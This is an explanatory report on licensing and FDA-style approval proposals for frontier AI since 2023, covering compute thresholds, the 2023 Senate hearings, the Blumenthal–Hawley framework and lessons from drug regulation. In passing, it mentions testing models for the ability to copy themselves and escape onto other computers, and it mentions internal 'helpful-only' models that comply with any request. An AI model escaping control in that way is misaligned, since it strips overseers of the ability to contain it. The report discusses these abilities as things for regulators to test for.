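# Licensing and FDA-Style Approval for Frontier AI Models: Proposals Since 2023

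## What does it mean to require approval for an AI model?

Approval rules for frontier AI would make it illegal to train, use or release the most capable AI models without a government's permission. They are usually compared to the rules for medicines. In the United States, a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has accepted the evidence for it. *Certified Safe* (2024), a blueprint for an AI version, defines "approval regulation" as any scheme in which a firm cannot legally market a product, or sometimes even develop it, until a regulator has approved it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. Senators, scholars, campaigners and some heads of AI companies have proposed versions of the idea since 2023. American states have so far taken a different approach. California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier AI, which the American Enterprise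 Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The debate is hard to follow partly because people use "licensing", "approval", "registration" and "testing" almost interchangeably, even though the four differ a great deal in who can stop which activities.

### Frontier models and compute thresholds

A frontier model is, loosely, a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its day. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) narrowed the term to highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Foundation models, such as those behind chatbots, learn from broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The definition includes models that have not been proven dangerous because nobody knows what a new model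 can do until it has been tested thoroughly, and a rule limited to proven dangers would come too late. The paper conceded that its definition was too imprecise for a statute.

Legislators therefore tend to use compute thresholds, which apply rules to models trained with more than a set number of operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) notes that one Nvidia A100, a standard AI chip of the early 2020s, performs 312 trillion operations a second at its rated speed, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take about ten thousand chips running continuously for a year. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required companies to report on models above 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25. California's law covers foundation models above 10^26 (AGORA, *California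 SB 53*, 2025).

Training compute is a practical measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, an outsider such as a cloud provider can check it, and it tracks capability, though only very roughly. Better algorithms keep lowering the computation needed for a given ability, and improvements made after the main training run can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. In 2024, Heim and Koessler still favored counting only the main run, partly because later fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total. Developers have since put far more computation into the later stages, and California's law counts them. Heim and Koessler want the threshold to serve as a first filter for models that deserve scrutiny, with tests of each model determining what safeguards it needs.

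### The points at which a government could say no

Suppose a company called Northfield is building a model called Larch. Training runs from January to May and uses 3 × 10^26 operations. It produces a file of numbers called the model's weights, and anyone who copies that file has the model. Northfield's engineers start using Larch in June. The company plans to release it to the public in September, either as a service running on Northfield's computers or by publishing the weights for anyone to download.

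The June step is internal deployment, which *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines as making a system available for use exclusively within the organisation that developed it. This step can itself cause harm. Companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and may let them read private code or launch new training runs. By September, Larch will have spent three months helping to build its successor. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also notes that companies often use their most advanced systems internally before anyone outside sees them.

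A government could require permission at any of these points. *Certified Safe* would require Northfield to get a "Training Authorization" before January. To apply, Northfield would submit details of the model, a timeline, estimates of how its abilities would grow, and proof of agreed security measures. The main argument for requiring permission this early is that a spy can steal the weights as soon as they exist. The drawback is that the regulator has to judge a model before it is built.

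Permission before internal deployment is the least settled of the three. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) lists a duty to evaluate internal models before using them to develop their successors among the more practical current ideas, but asks who would set the criteria and who would decide whether a model had met them. Existing law covers internal deployment unevenly. California law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so Northfield's internal use of Larch over the summer would not count as deployment. Northfield would have to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In Europe, the AI Act covers systems put into service for a company's "own use", which Kwon and Casper read as suggesting that the Act applies to internal deployment,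 while *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats this as an open question.

Requiring permission before release is closest to how governments regulate drugs, and it is what most people picture. Anderljung and colleagues thought it might not be enough by itself, because a model can leak before release and a developer may never intend to release it widely.

### Registration, licence, approval and test

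| | Who acts first | Who has to prove what | If the government does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | The company files its details | The company proves nothing about safety; the state must show that a filing is missing or false | The company goes ahead |
| Developer licence | The company applies for permission to build or release a class of models | The company shows that it is fit to do so; a regulator that wants the licence back must normally justify revoking it | An applicant waits; a licence holder goes ahead |
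| Model approval | The company submits evidence about one model | The company shows that this model is safe enough | The model waits, unless the law treats silence as consent |
| Informing test | Testers examine the model, usually by agreement with the company | Testers have to find the danger | The company goes ahead |

Suppose that in July, Northfield's staff find that Larch can write working attacks on several widely used programs. The company adds safeguards, which block most but not all attempts to get this help. Northfield thinks that is good enough for September.

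New York's RAISE Act contains a registration rule that looks much like a licence. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the Act on 27 March 2026, as the law firm Wiley reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the relevant section, in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), "no large frontier developer may develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current disclosure statement on file. But the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the section gives the state no ground for refusing one. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, which is trivial for a company of this size. The rule doesn't prevent Northfield from releasing Larch in September, once it has filed and paid its share of the office's costs. Other parts of the Act require safety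 frameworks and incident reports, so the state may well learn about the attacks that way.

Under a developer licence, the regulator would have examined Northfield earlier. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that a licence to develop could depend on security against theft, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each new training run. If Northfield had met those conditions last year, it could release Larch in September without a separate decision, unless the licence required one. A regulator worried by the July findings would have to open a case against a company it had already licensed, and if its only sanction were revocation, it would have to threaten the whole business to stop one model. Writers do not use the term "licence" consistently. Anderljung and colleagues also describe a "deployment license" for a single new model, which is the same as model approval.

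Under an approval requirement, the July findings would block Larch's release by default. Northfield would submit its results, the regulator would ask about the attacks that still get through, and the September release would be delayed until the regulator accepted the answer. The regulator could also approve the release with conditions, such as limiting it to vetted security firms. The effect of a requirement like this depends heavily on what happens if the regulator doesn't respond in time. The 1938 drug law gave the FDA sixty days to refuse a new drug, after which the maker could sell it. If an AI law set the same deadline and the agency was short of staff, approval would work like registration with a two-month delay for most models.

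An informing test produces knowledge about a model without changing who decides whether to release it. The main American tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the Commerce Secretary announced the new name and, as Carvao (2025) noted, a shift of emphasis from safety to secure innovation. Its web page now uses the name *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, because the federal government has replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate. Under either name, the centre makes voluntary agreements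 with developers and evaluates capabilities that may threaten national security, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. In May 2026 NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for evaluations before release. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also tests frontier models by agreement with their developers.

If CAISI's testers spent August on Larch and found a worse attack than Northfield had found, they would tell Northfield. The company could fix the safeguard, postpone the release or go ahead as planned.

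A test can be compulsory without having the power to block a release. California requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments by the time they release a model, so Northfield could publish an alarming summary and release Larch the same morning without breaking the rule. Conversely, a nominally voluntary review is close to an approval rule if companies dare not refuse it. When the White House was close to finishing a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release, Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, listed whether the scheme was truly voluntary among the unanswered questions.

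### Permission beforehand, powers afterwards

Governments and courts can also act after a model is released. If criminals used Larch to break into a hospital's network in November, a regulator might issue a corrective order, which would require Northfield to repair a named safeguard or pay penalties, or a recall, which would require it to withdraw the model. The hospital might also sue. All of these actions would come after the attack, and the burden of proof would have moved from Northfield to the regulator or hospital, which would have to show that something went wrong.

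A lawsuit over harm caused by an algorithm would be hard to win. In *An FDA for Algorithms*, Tutt (2017) pointed out that other people can copy, modify and reuse an algorithm in ways its author never imagined, which makes it difficult to say how much the author is to blame. Tutt also thought that court enforcement after the fact was too blunt to keep unsafe products off the market.

How well a recall works depends on how the model was released. If Larch runs on Northfield's computers, Northfield can switch it off. Rasser (2026) describes a similar case in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, in which two of the most capable American models were offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026 because of the US government. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within a week, Anderljung and colleagues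 record, users had posted the files on several websites. No order can retrieve those copies, so if a developer plans to publish a model's weights, refusing approval has little effect unless the refusal comes before release.

Powers used after a model's release have a clear advantage over approval because regulators can respond to what the model has done, whereas an approval agency must rely on predictions. Anderljung and colleagues took licensing seriously but thought it warranted only for the riskiest AI activities, and only where other approaches looked inadequate. They worried that rules made too early would reflect a poor understanding of the technology and be hard to change.

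### How "FDA for AI" became the shorthand

The idea predates the current models. In 2017 Tutt, then a lawyer at the US Justice Department writing in a personal capacity, proposed that nobody should sell or distribute certain complex and dangerous algorithms until a federal agency had found them safe and effective for their intended use. Most software would not have needed approval. The article sketched a scale from "white box" programs, which follow set instructions, to self-improving systems, and reserved close scrutiny for the opaque and dangerous types. One sample standard required 95% confidence that a self-driving car's software would have fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. The agency could also approve such software for use only on motorways.

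Tutt chose the FDA as a model because experts cannot reliably predict from the design of a drug or a machine-learning system what it will do, so they have to test it under controlled conditions. The agency's history was another reason. In 1937 a medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than a hundred people, and the following year Congress gave the FDA the power to review drugs before sale. Tutt hoped that AI could be regulated before a similar disaster. The analogy fits frontier models less well than it fitted the cars, because "safe for its intended use" is a hard standard to apply to something people use for everything from tax advice to chemistry.

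The phrase "FDA for AI" caught on anyway. In a January 2022 poll cited by Anderljung and colleagues, 52% of Americans surveyed favoured a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance, much as the FDA does. The AI Now Institute, a research group that has collected uses of the phrase going back to 2017, sees the appeal of making companies vet their systems before release, but warns of box-ticking and of regulators favouring the firms they oversee. Opponents adopted the label too, as in the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*. In October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called for an FDA-style approval system, as Shibu (2026) reported in *The 'Godfather of AI' Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*.

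Some people who cite the FDA as a model want something different from what it does. *Certified Safe* bases most of its design on aircraft certification. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, mainly asked a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 for an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. This would be a developer licence, but Altman also proposed tests that each model would have to pass before release.

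## What did senators and witnesses propose in 2023?

Congress began seriously discussing licensing on 16 May 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT, when the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held the first in a series of hearings. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired it, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was the senior Republican. The witnesses were Altman; Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University and a long-standing critic of current AI; and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer.

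The session was friendly. Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full Senate Judiciary Committee, could not recall large companies ever coming to "plead with us to regulate them", according to the committee's official transcript, *Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* reports that Blumenthal told reporters afterwards that Altman was "night and day compared to other CEOs".

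Much of the urgency came from regret about social media. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields internet companies from most liability for what their users post, and senators of both parties thought Congress had been too lenient with those companies for too long. All three witnesses accepted that AI companies should be liable for harm they cause, but they disagreed about whether a company should also need permission first.

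### Altman's licence

In his opening statement, Altman suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above some level of capability. He gave details when John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three rules they would make. Besides an agency that could grant and revoke licences, Altman wanted a fixed set of tests for dangerous abilities, such as a model copying itself and escaping onto other computers. Experts independent of both the company and the agency would then check whether the model met the stated thresholds.

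Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked how a law would define the models that need a licence. Altman said a compute threshold would be easiest, though it would have to change, probably downward as algorithms improved. He preferred to base the definition on what a model can do, such as manipulate people's behaviour or beliefs, or help create new biological agents.

The first example, persuasion, is hard to reconcile with what Altman told Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, at the same hearing. He said licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today" but for the approach of artificial general intelligence, loosely meaning AI that can do most of what people can do with their minds. Yet Marcus had already told the subcommittee about early research in which chatbots shifted their users' opinions. If persuasion is the test, a licensing law might well have covered products already on sale.

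Altman was more cautious in his follow-up answers of 22 June, *Questions for the Record* (2023). He supported "registration, disclosure, and licensing requirements" for future generations of the most capable models, and compared these requirements to the licences used in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. Licence holders "could be required" to assess risks before release and to adopt strong security. He left open how to define the models and how to spare smaller firms.

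Kennedy had also asked for a specific list of tests that a model must pass before release. Altman replied by describing OpenAI's own process, in which a safety board reviewed models with substantially new abilities. Sometimes the company set a numerical target, such as a refusal rate in one category of risk. At other times it judged that its understanding of the risks had "converged" to a stable point. That may be a sensible way for a company to decide, but a regulator would struggle to defend refusing a licence on that basis. Altman acknowledged that OpenAI and its competitors were still developing standard tests for dangerous capabilities, so the agency would have started work without the tests it was supposed to enforce.

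Altman later changed his position. By May 2025, he was asking senators for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025).

### Marcus's safety review

Marcus made three proposals to Kennedy. The first was a safety review like the FDA's before any widespread deployment. A developer would have to present a safety case, meaning an evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough to use. Marcus wanted the safety case to explain why the benefits outweigh the harms, and he wanted qualified outside scientists to review it. The second proposal was an agency that would monitor systems after release and could recall them. The third was funding for research on trustworthy AI.

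Under Marcus's proposal, the number of users would determine when a system needs review. He thought that if a company wants to give something to 100 million people, "somebody has to have their eyeballs on it". A company could first release a system to a million or ten million people, so that problems would emerge while it was still possible to contain them. In *Replies to Senate Queries* (2023), Marcus compared the process to clinical trials and peer review. Small research deployments would need little more than registration, while examiners could ask for more data or further safeguards for larger ones.

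Counting users makes sense for the harms that worried Marcus most in 2023, such as false medical advice, political manipulation and misinformation, because these grow with the audience. It works much less well for a model that is dangerous even when few people use it. Marcus's rule would require a full review of a mediocre chatbot with 100 million users, but no review of Larch during the summer when only Northfield's engineers are using it, however good Larch is at attacking other programs.

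An agency may also have trouble reviewing programs that outsiders build around a company's model, as Marcus's own example suggests. A few weeks after OpenAI released plugins for ChatGPT, somebody built Auto-GPT, a free program that let a model use the internet and work with source code. Marcus said an outside agency should demand reassurance about cybersecurity before a product like that is released. But OpenAI did not make Auto-GPT, and the author of a free program is unlikely to have the staff to prepare a safety case. The agency would have had to question OpenAI about the plugins and rely on it to foresee what other people would build.

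Marcus also asked for the "licensing and watermarking" of all deployed generative AI so that people could trace harm to its source. Such a licence sounds more like registration than permission to deploy.

### Montgomery's case against a new agency

*Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM* (2023) argues that Congress should regulate the uses of AI, an approach IBM called "precision regulation". Montgomery wrote that regulating the technology itself would be "a serious error". She compared AI to a wrench, which can help assemble a desk or an airplane but does not determine the rules for either. A chatbot that recommends restaurants would face light rules, while a system that helps decide who gets credit, housing or a job would face strict ones. The company would have to assess the stricter-regulated system's effects, test it for bias and attest that it had done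 so, but nobody would have to approve the result.

This position weakened somewhat under questioning. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, asked whether there should be an agency, and Montgomery said "I don't think so". Asked whether companies should need a licence to produce such tools, Montgomery said "some of them, potentially, yes". Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, objected that existing regulators lacked money and legal powers, and Montgomery agreed. When Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, asked whether one could imagine the need for a specialised agency, the answer was "Oh, absolutely".

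IBM took an even firmer position afterwards. In *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery* (2023), dated 5 June, the company asked for existing agencies with technical expertise to handle enforcement, for federal law to override state laws on the same subject, and for individuals to have no right to sue. In an opinion piece for The Hill, Montgomery (2023) wrote that Congress should use what it already had rather than create "something new from scratch".

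Hirono's objection to regulating by use was that the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud. The developer of a general-purpose model does not know at release how people will use it. Montgomery's answer, in effect, was that the law can pursue whoever misuses the tool, so a lender that discriminates is responsible whether a person or a program made the decision. That seems right for lending, but it is a poor answer for the new biological agents on Altman's list, because finding the culprit afterwards would do little to repair the harm.

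### How the senators responded

Senators from both parties supported a new agency to regulate AI. Graham was the most enthusiastic supporter of licensing. He pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and said AI should have an agency "more nimble and smarter than Congress" that could put a company out of business. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, had reached a similar view. He thought Congress could not keep up with technology, and cited the commissions that earlier Congresses created for the railroads and Wall Street. He had sponsored a House bill to create a digital regulator the year before and planned to reintroduce it with Michael Bennet of Colorado.

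Hawley was the main sceptic, objecting to agencies rather than to regulation. Hawley said agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate" and proposed a federal right to sue instead. Marcus replied that a lawsuit can take a decade or more and that nobody knew which laws applied to, for example, a foreign government producing billions of pieces of misinformation. Hawley answered that the threat alone is powerful, and asked how IBM would like to be sued for $100 billion. This is a fair point about large companies with money to lose, but a right to sue still leaves the decision to release a model entirely with the company.

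Blumenthal would soon put licensing at the head of a legislative plan, but in May he sounded unconvinced. He said that for every success in government regulation "you can think of five failures", and that this was true of the FDA, among other agencies. He also said companies would "run circles around" a new agency that lacked money and scientific expertise. Kennedy was not sure about an FDA-style review either. He asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the new rules, and Altman replied, "I love my current job". Hirono could not picture a licensing scheme that covered so vast a technology, and thought designing one would take a great deal of work.

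Hawley also brought up an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. None of the witnesses wanted the pause as written. Marcus had signed the letter but wanted to hold back mass deployment, not research, until developers had good safety cases. Altman said OpenAI had waited more than six months to release GPT-4 after training it, and preferred safety standards that a model would have to meet "before training". Booker thought the discussion unrealistic because no institution could enforce a pause. His objection supports creating a licensing agency as much as it counts against a pause, although nobody at the hearing said so.

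### From hearings to a framework

By the next hearing in the series, on 25 July, Blumenthal had decided to support licensing. The witnesses were Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. A few days earlier, seven companies had made voluntary safety commitments at the White House, which Blumenthal welcomed but called "unspecific and unenforceable". The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation* (2024) records that he now saw bipartisan support forming for a set of rules, starting with licences for companies engaged in high-risk AI development. The rules also included testing and auditing by independent third parties or, preferably, a new agency; limits on the use of AI in elections and nuclear warfare; and transparency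 about what models can do.

In his opening remarks, Amodei gave a reason to act before release. He said Anthropic had spent six months studying biological weapons with outside specialists and was concerned that AI could let many more people misuse biology. Hawley still focused on lawsuits in his opening remarks. He and Blumenthal had by then introduced a bill to deny AI companies Section 230 protection, and he argued that rights mean nothing to people who cannot enforce them in court.

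The two senators announced their Bipartisan Framework for a U.S. AI Act on 8 September 2023, according to Inside Privacy (2023), a law firm's blog. The framework is a one-page outline, and licensing is the first of its five "pillars". AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) reproduces the text.

Companies would need a licence to develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. The requirement covers both the powerful models that concerned Altman and the risky uses that concerned Montgomery. It also goes further than Altman's proposal in May, because it would include GPT-4, which was already on the market.

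A company would have to register information about its models and maintain programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and reporting adverse incidents.

An independent oversight body could audit companies that apply for licences. It would cooperate with other enforcers and report on technical developments and AI's economic effects, including those on employment. Congress would consider letting state attorneys general enforce the same rules.

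The regulator's staff would be subject to "strong conflict of interest rules" meant to limit regulatory capture and the revolving door, in which officials move between an agency and the companies it regulates. This looks like a response to Hawley's complaint about agencies, but the text has no specific rule, such as a ban on working for an AI company for some years after leaving.

The other four pillars were legal liability for harms, including a private right to sue; export controls on advanced AI; transparency about models and their failures; and protections for consumers and children.

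### What the framework left open

Northfield's Larch would surely count as a sophisticated general-purpose model under these provisions. But the framework has no compute threshold or list of capabilities, so a smaller company with a model somewhat weaker than GPT-4 could not tell whether it needed a licence. Altman had suggested both compute and capability thresholds in May, but the senators adopted neither.

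The text also does not specify what Northfield is licensed to do. Most of the wording fits a developer licence, because the oversight body audits "companies seeking licenses" and developers have to maintain programmes. *Oversight of AI* (2023), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, likewise described companies that would register and "pursue a license" while submitting information about their models. Under a developer licence, Northfield would need no separate decision on Larch. But the framework also calls for information about individual models and for testing before deployment, which would fit model approval just as well. It does not specify whether Northfield could train Larch before it had a licence, or whether its engineers could use the model internally over the summer.

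The framework's most important omission is a standard for test results. When Northfield's staff discovered Larch's attacks in July, the company was doing what the framework calls for, since it had a working testing programme. But the framework doesn't specify how bad a result must be before the oversight body refuses a licence, or even state that the body can refuse one because of a test result. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, made a related point in its comments on the framework, arguing that someone must define the relevant safety, responsibility and harm before anyone can license AI developers appropriately. The framework also omits the power to revoke a licence, which Graham and Altman had readily agreed on.

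The framework also sets no deadline for a decision and has no rule on whether a lack of response counts as approval. It provides no appeal if the body refuses. A statute would have to settle who hears appeals and whether Larch stays off the market during an appeal, which could last most of Larch's commercial life.

Some of these omissions are to be expected in a one-page text. The senators presented it as a draft for discussion, and Blumenthal said at the hearing on 12 September that neither of them had "pride of ownership". But the text avoided the choices that determine whether a licence can stop a model, even though both senators had voiced doubts in May about how well agencies work.

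The September witnesses mostly discussed the framework as a whole. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called it a "strong and positive" step, according to Crowell & Moring, and supported its distinction between companies that develop AI and companies that deploy it. He also wanted "safety brakes" for AI that controls critical infrastructure, like the circuit breakers in a building. In his written testimony, *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly* (2023), he called legislation critical to effective oversight.

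William Dally, chief scientist of the chip maker Nvidia, accepted that frontier models might have unexpected abilities that are hard to detect, and that companies should not release models before they are safe. He also argued that no country or company controls a "chokepoint" for AI. If that is right, an American licensing requirement can keep a model off the American market but cannot stop similar models from appearing elsewhere.

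Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, made the criticism most relevant to licensing. He considered audits, assessments and certifications useful half-measures that tend to give lawmakers "the illusion that we've done enough". He also complained that lawmakers who go straight to guardrails never ask whether a particular system should exist at all. The framework's licence conditions are largely of the kind he criticised. They would give a regulator many documents to inspect but no stated ground for refusing a licence to a company whose documents were in order.

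Inside Privacy reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal ready by the end of 2023, but the year ended without one. The one-page framework was still only a proposal when AGORA collected its copy in September 2024, and the two senators did not introduce a bill on testing advanced models until 2025.

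## How does drug approval work, and how much of it would carry over to AI?

The Blumenthal–Hawley framework had no standard for refusing a licence. American drug law has had a fairly strict one since 1962, and a drug company knows years in advance which tests it must run to meet that standard.

### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A new drug starts in the laboratory and is then tested in animals. According to the Merck Manuals' *Drug Design and Development*, two things must happen before human trials. An ethics committee called an institutional review board must approve the trial plan, and the company must file an investigational new drug application with the FDA, which includes the results of the animal studies. If the FDA does not object within 30 days, the trial can begin.

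Human trials normally have three phases before approval. The FDA gives these typical figures:

| | Participants | Length | Main purpose | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 people, often healthy | Several months | Find a safe dose | About 70% |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | See whether the drug works, and its side effects | About 33% |
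| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Confirm the benefit and find rarer side effects | 25–30% |

Multiplied, these percentages imply that only 6% or 7% of the drugs that enter human trials get through all three phases. MedShadow, a non-profit health publication, puts the share that reaches the market at about one in eight, so both numbers are rough. Friends of Cancer Research's *Drug Approval Process* estimates that it takes 8.5 years on average to get from laboratory discovery to approval.

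After the trials, the company submits a new drug application with its trial results, manufacturing data and a proposed label. The FDA takes up to 60 days to check that the application is complete. For most drugs with a new active ingredient, it then aims to decide within ten months, or within six if the drug would be a major improvement on existing treatments. If the agency misses that goal, the drug stays off the market. By contrast, a trial can start if the FDA doesn't object in time, and under the 1938 law a drug could be sold if the agency didn't act within 60 days, until Congress ended that rule in 1962.

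The same 1962 law also required drugs to work. It passed after thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in other countries had prescribed for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects. The FDA had declined to approve thalidomide. Since 1962, a company has had to show that its drug is safe for the use on the label and provide "substantial evidence" of its effectiveness from "adequate and well-controlled investigations". The FDA traditionally took this to mean two successful trials, but since 1997 the law has let it accept one trial with supporting evidence.

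"Safe" here means the benefits justify the risks. Reviewers may accept a cancer drug that makes most patients very ill, but they would reject a hay fever pill with the same side effects. To make the comparison possible, the FDA and the company agree beforehand on endpoints, the outcomes the trial will measure. Some are surrogates, such as a shrinking tumour, which researchers can observe before they know whether patients live longer.

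The FDA-approved label lists a drug's uses, doses and warnings. The company can promote the drug only for those uses, but doctors may prescribe it for others.

Once the drug is on sale, companies must report side effects, and doctors and patients can report them too. The FDA can require more studies, change the warnings or withdraw its approval. This oversight after approval is the weakest part of the system. Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* (2024) cites a study of the drugs the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further research, and had submitted results for another eight. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) likewise found that the agency's power drops sharply once a drug is on the market.

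### How the power to refuse works in advance

FDA approval has most of its effect before the agency decides anything. Suppose a company thinks its new drug has a 60% chance of working. Without the FDA, it might skip a large trial and start selling the drug immediately, but to get approval it has to run one. If the trial costs $100 million and approval would be worth $1 billion, the expected payoff is $600 million, so the trial is well worth running. If the company thinks the drug has only a 5% chance, the expected payoff is $50 million, which is less than the trial costs, so the company drops the drug, and a product that probably doesn't work stays off the market without the FDA having to review it.

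Roughly speaking, the regulator in the economic models that Carpenter and Ezell survey usually wants stronger evidence than the company would need to convince itself, so the company tests more than it otherwise would. The main cost of approval is therefore the experiments, and the review itself costs much less.

Misleading the FDA could also delay a company's future approvals. Even a rich drug company depends on these, because patents make new drugs more profitable than old ones. This incentive would probably carry over well to AI, since developers replace their models much faster than drug companies replace their drugs. Fines are a weaker incentive, and the AI Now Institute notes that large technology companies often treat them as an ordinary business expense.

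Approval also changes how buyers behave. A patient who recovers after taking a pill cannot tell whether the pill helped, so it is hard to tell a good drug from a useless one without the outside evidence that required trials produce. The AI Now Institute credits the FDA with turning a trade full of quacks into a market that draws people to the United States. Doctors and insurers add a second check, because they can refuse to prescribe or pay for an FDA-approved drug they don't trust.

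AI has few equivalents of the prescribing doctor. The buyer of an AI system is often an employer, a bank or a police force, while its mistakes harm job applicants, borrowers and suspects. Government approval could make an employer more confident in a hiring tool without giving applicants any way to refuse it.

### Where AI fits the model badly

Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell set out the most careful comparison. Carpenter is a political scientist at Harvard who has written a history of the FDA. They define approval regulation much as *Certified Safe* does: a company must run tests, and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may take its next step. Both parts are necessary. Biden's executive order required developers to report test results but gave nobody a veto, so it was not approval regulation.

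They then ask what makes the system work for drugs and whether the same conditions hold for frontier AI. They don't think any of the gaps is necessarily permanent.

An AI model is much harder to define as a product than a drug is. A drug's molecule stays the same wherever people take it, so the FDA can combine results from thousands of patients. But customers can fine-tune an AI model (train it further on their own data) or build software around it that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. Either change can make the model more dangerous, and it is unclear how large a change creates a new product that needs its own approval. Conversely, a new model with nearly the same design and training data as an old one might not need a full review.

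Part of this problem is legal, and a legislature could fix it, just as statutes helped create drug law categories such as the "investigational new drug". Carpenter and Ezell also mention research on models that resist harmful modification, but they leave open how much it will help.

An AI model can be dangerous before release, because someone could steal and use it even if it fails its tests. There is little risk of this with a drug that fails its trials. This difference is the main argument for requiring permission before training. Carpenter and Ezell add that a regulator could also require approval for the data centres that store the models.

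Drug companies have departments for dealing with the FDA, and the agency knows who they are. The leading AI developers are also well known, but far more companies build products on their models. These companies make decisions that affect safety, such as which safeguards to use, yet they often lack the expertise and model access that serious testing requires. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval works best in an industry with few firms. The rising cost of training frontier models tends to reduce the number of AI developers, while more efficient algorithms tend to increase it. Having fewer firms makes an industry easier to supervise but raises worries about competition.

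**Unknown harms.** Drug reviewers know roughly what could go wrong. For instance, they know that many drugs strain the liver, and they have decades of data on how to measure the damage and how often it becomes serious. For AI, Carpenter and Ezell distinguish two kinds of ignorance. In "Knightian uncertainty", named after the economist Frank Knight, people can list the possible events but cannot assign them probabilities. In "deep ambiguity", they cannot even list all the possible events.

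More testing helps with both, but only to a limited extent. Developers already use red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to the stress tests that regulators run on banks, and point out that the tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a large enough fall in house prices. Testers tend to look for disasters that somebody has already imagined. Reports of real incidents could add to the disasters they test for, as side-effect reports did for drugs, though the drug reporting system took many decades to build. How much evidence a regulator could reasonably demand in the meantime is a separate and difficult statistical question.

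A drug's side effects mostly fall on the people who take it, who have usually agreed to the risk. An AI model's worst effects could fall on people who have never used it, including people in other countries. Since an American veto would not bind companies abroad, Carpenter and Ezell conclude that countries would need to align their rules more closely for AI than for drugs. The history of drug regulation gives some reason for optimism that countries would not race to the bottom. European regulation was long looser than American regulation, but it moved toward the American standard, and many observers now consider it the stricter of the two.

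Medicines are hard to develop and sell secretly because companies must register their trials, hospitals take part in them, and insurers pay only for recognised products. An AI developer could train a model, or get alarming test results, without anyone outside the company knowing. Large training runs need huge amounts of computing power, so the companies that supply it could report them. But regulators would need inspectors to check that developers run the tests properly and share all the results. American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, and there is no similar workforce for frontier AI.

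Carpenter and Ezell consider the greatest obstacles to be the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk and the difficulty of enforcing rules on testing and release. They think the lack of indicators may matter most. It leaves regulators with nothing like the large samples and well-defined dangers of drug trials.

They suggest learning from lighter rules first, which is how the FDA's powers grew. A 1906 law let the government inspect medicines and remove bad ones from sale, three decades before the FDA could review new drugs in advance. The state laws that now require AI companies to report incidents could play a similar role.

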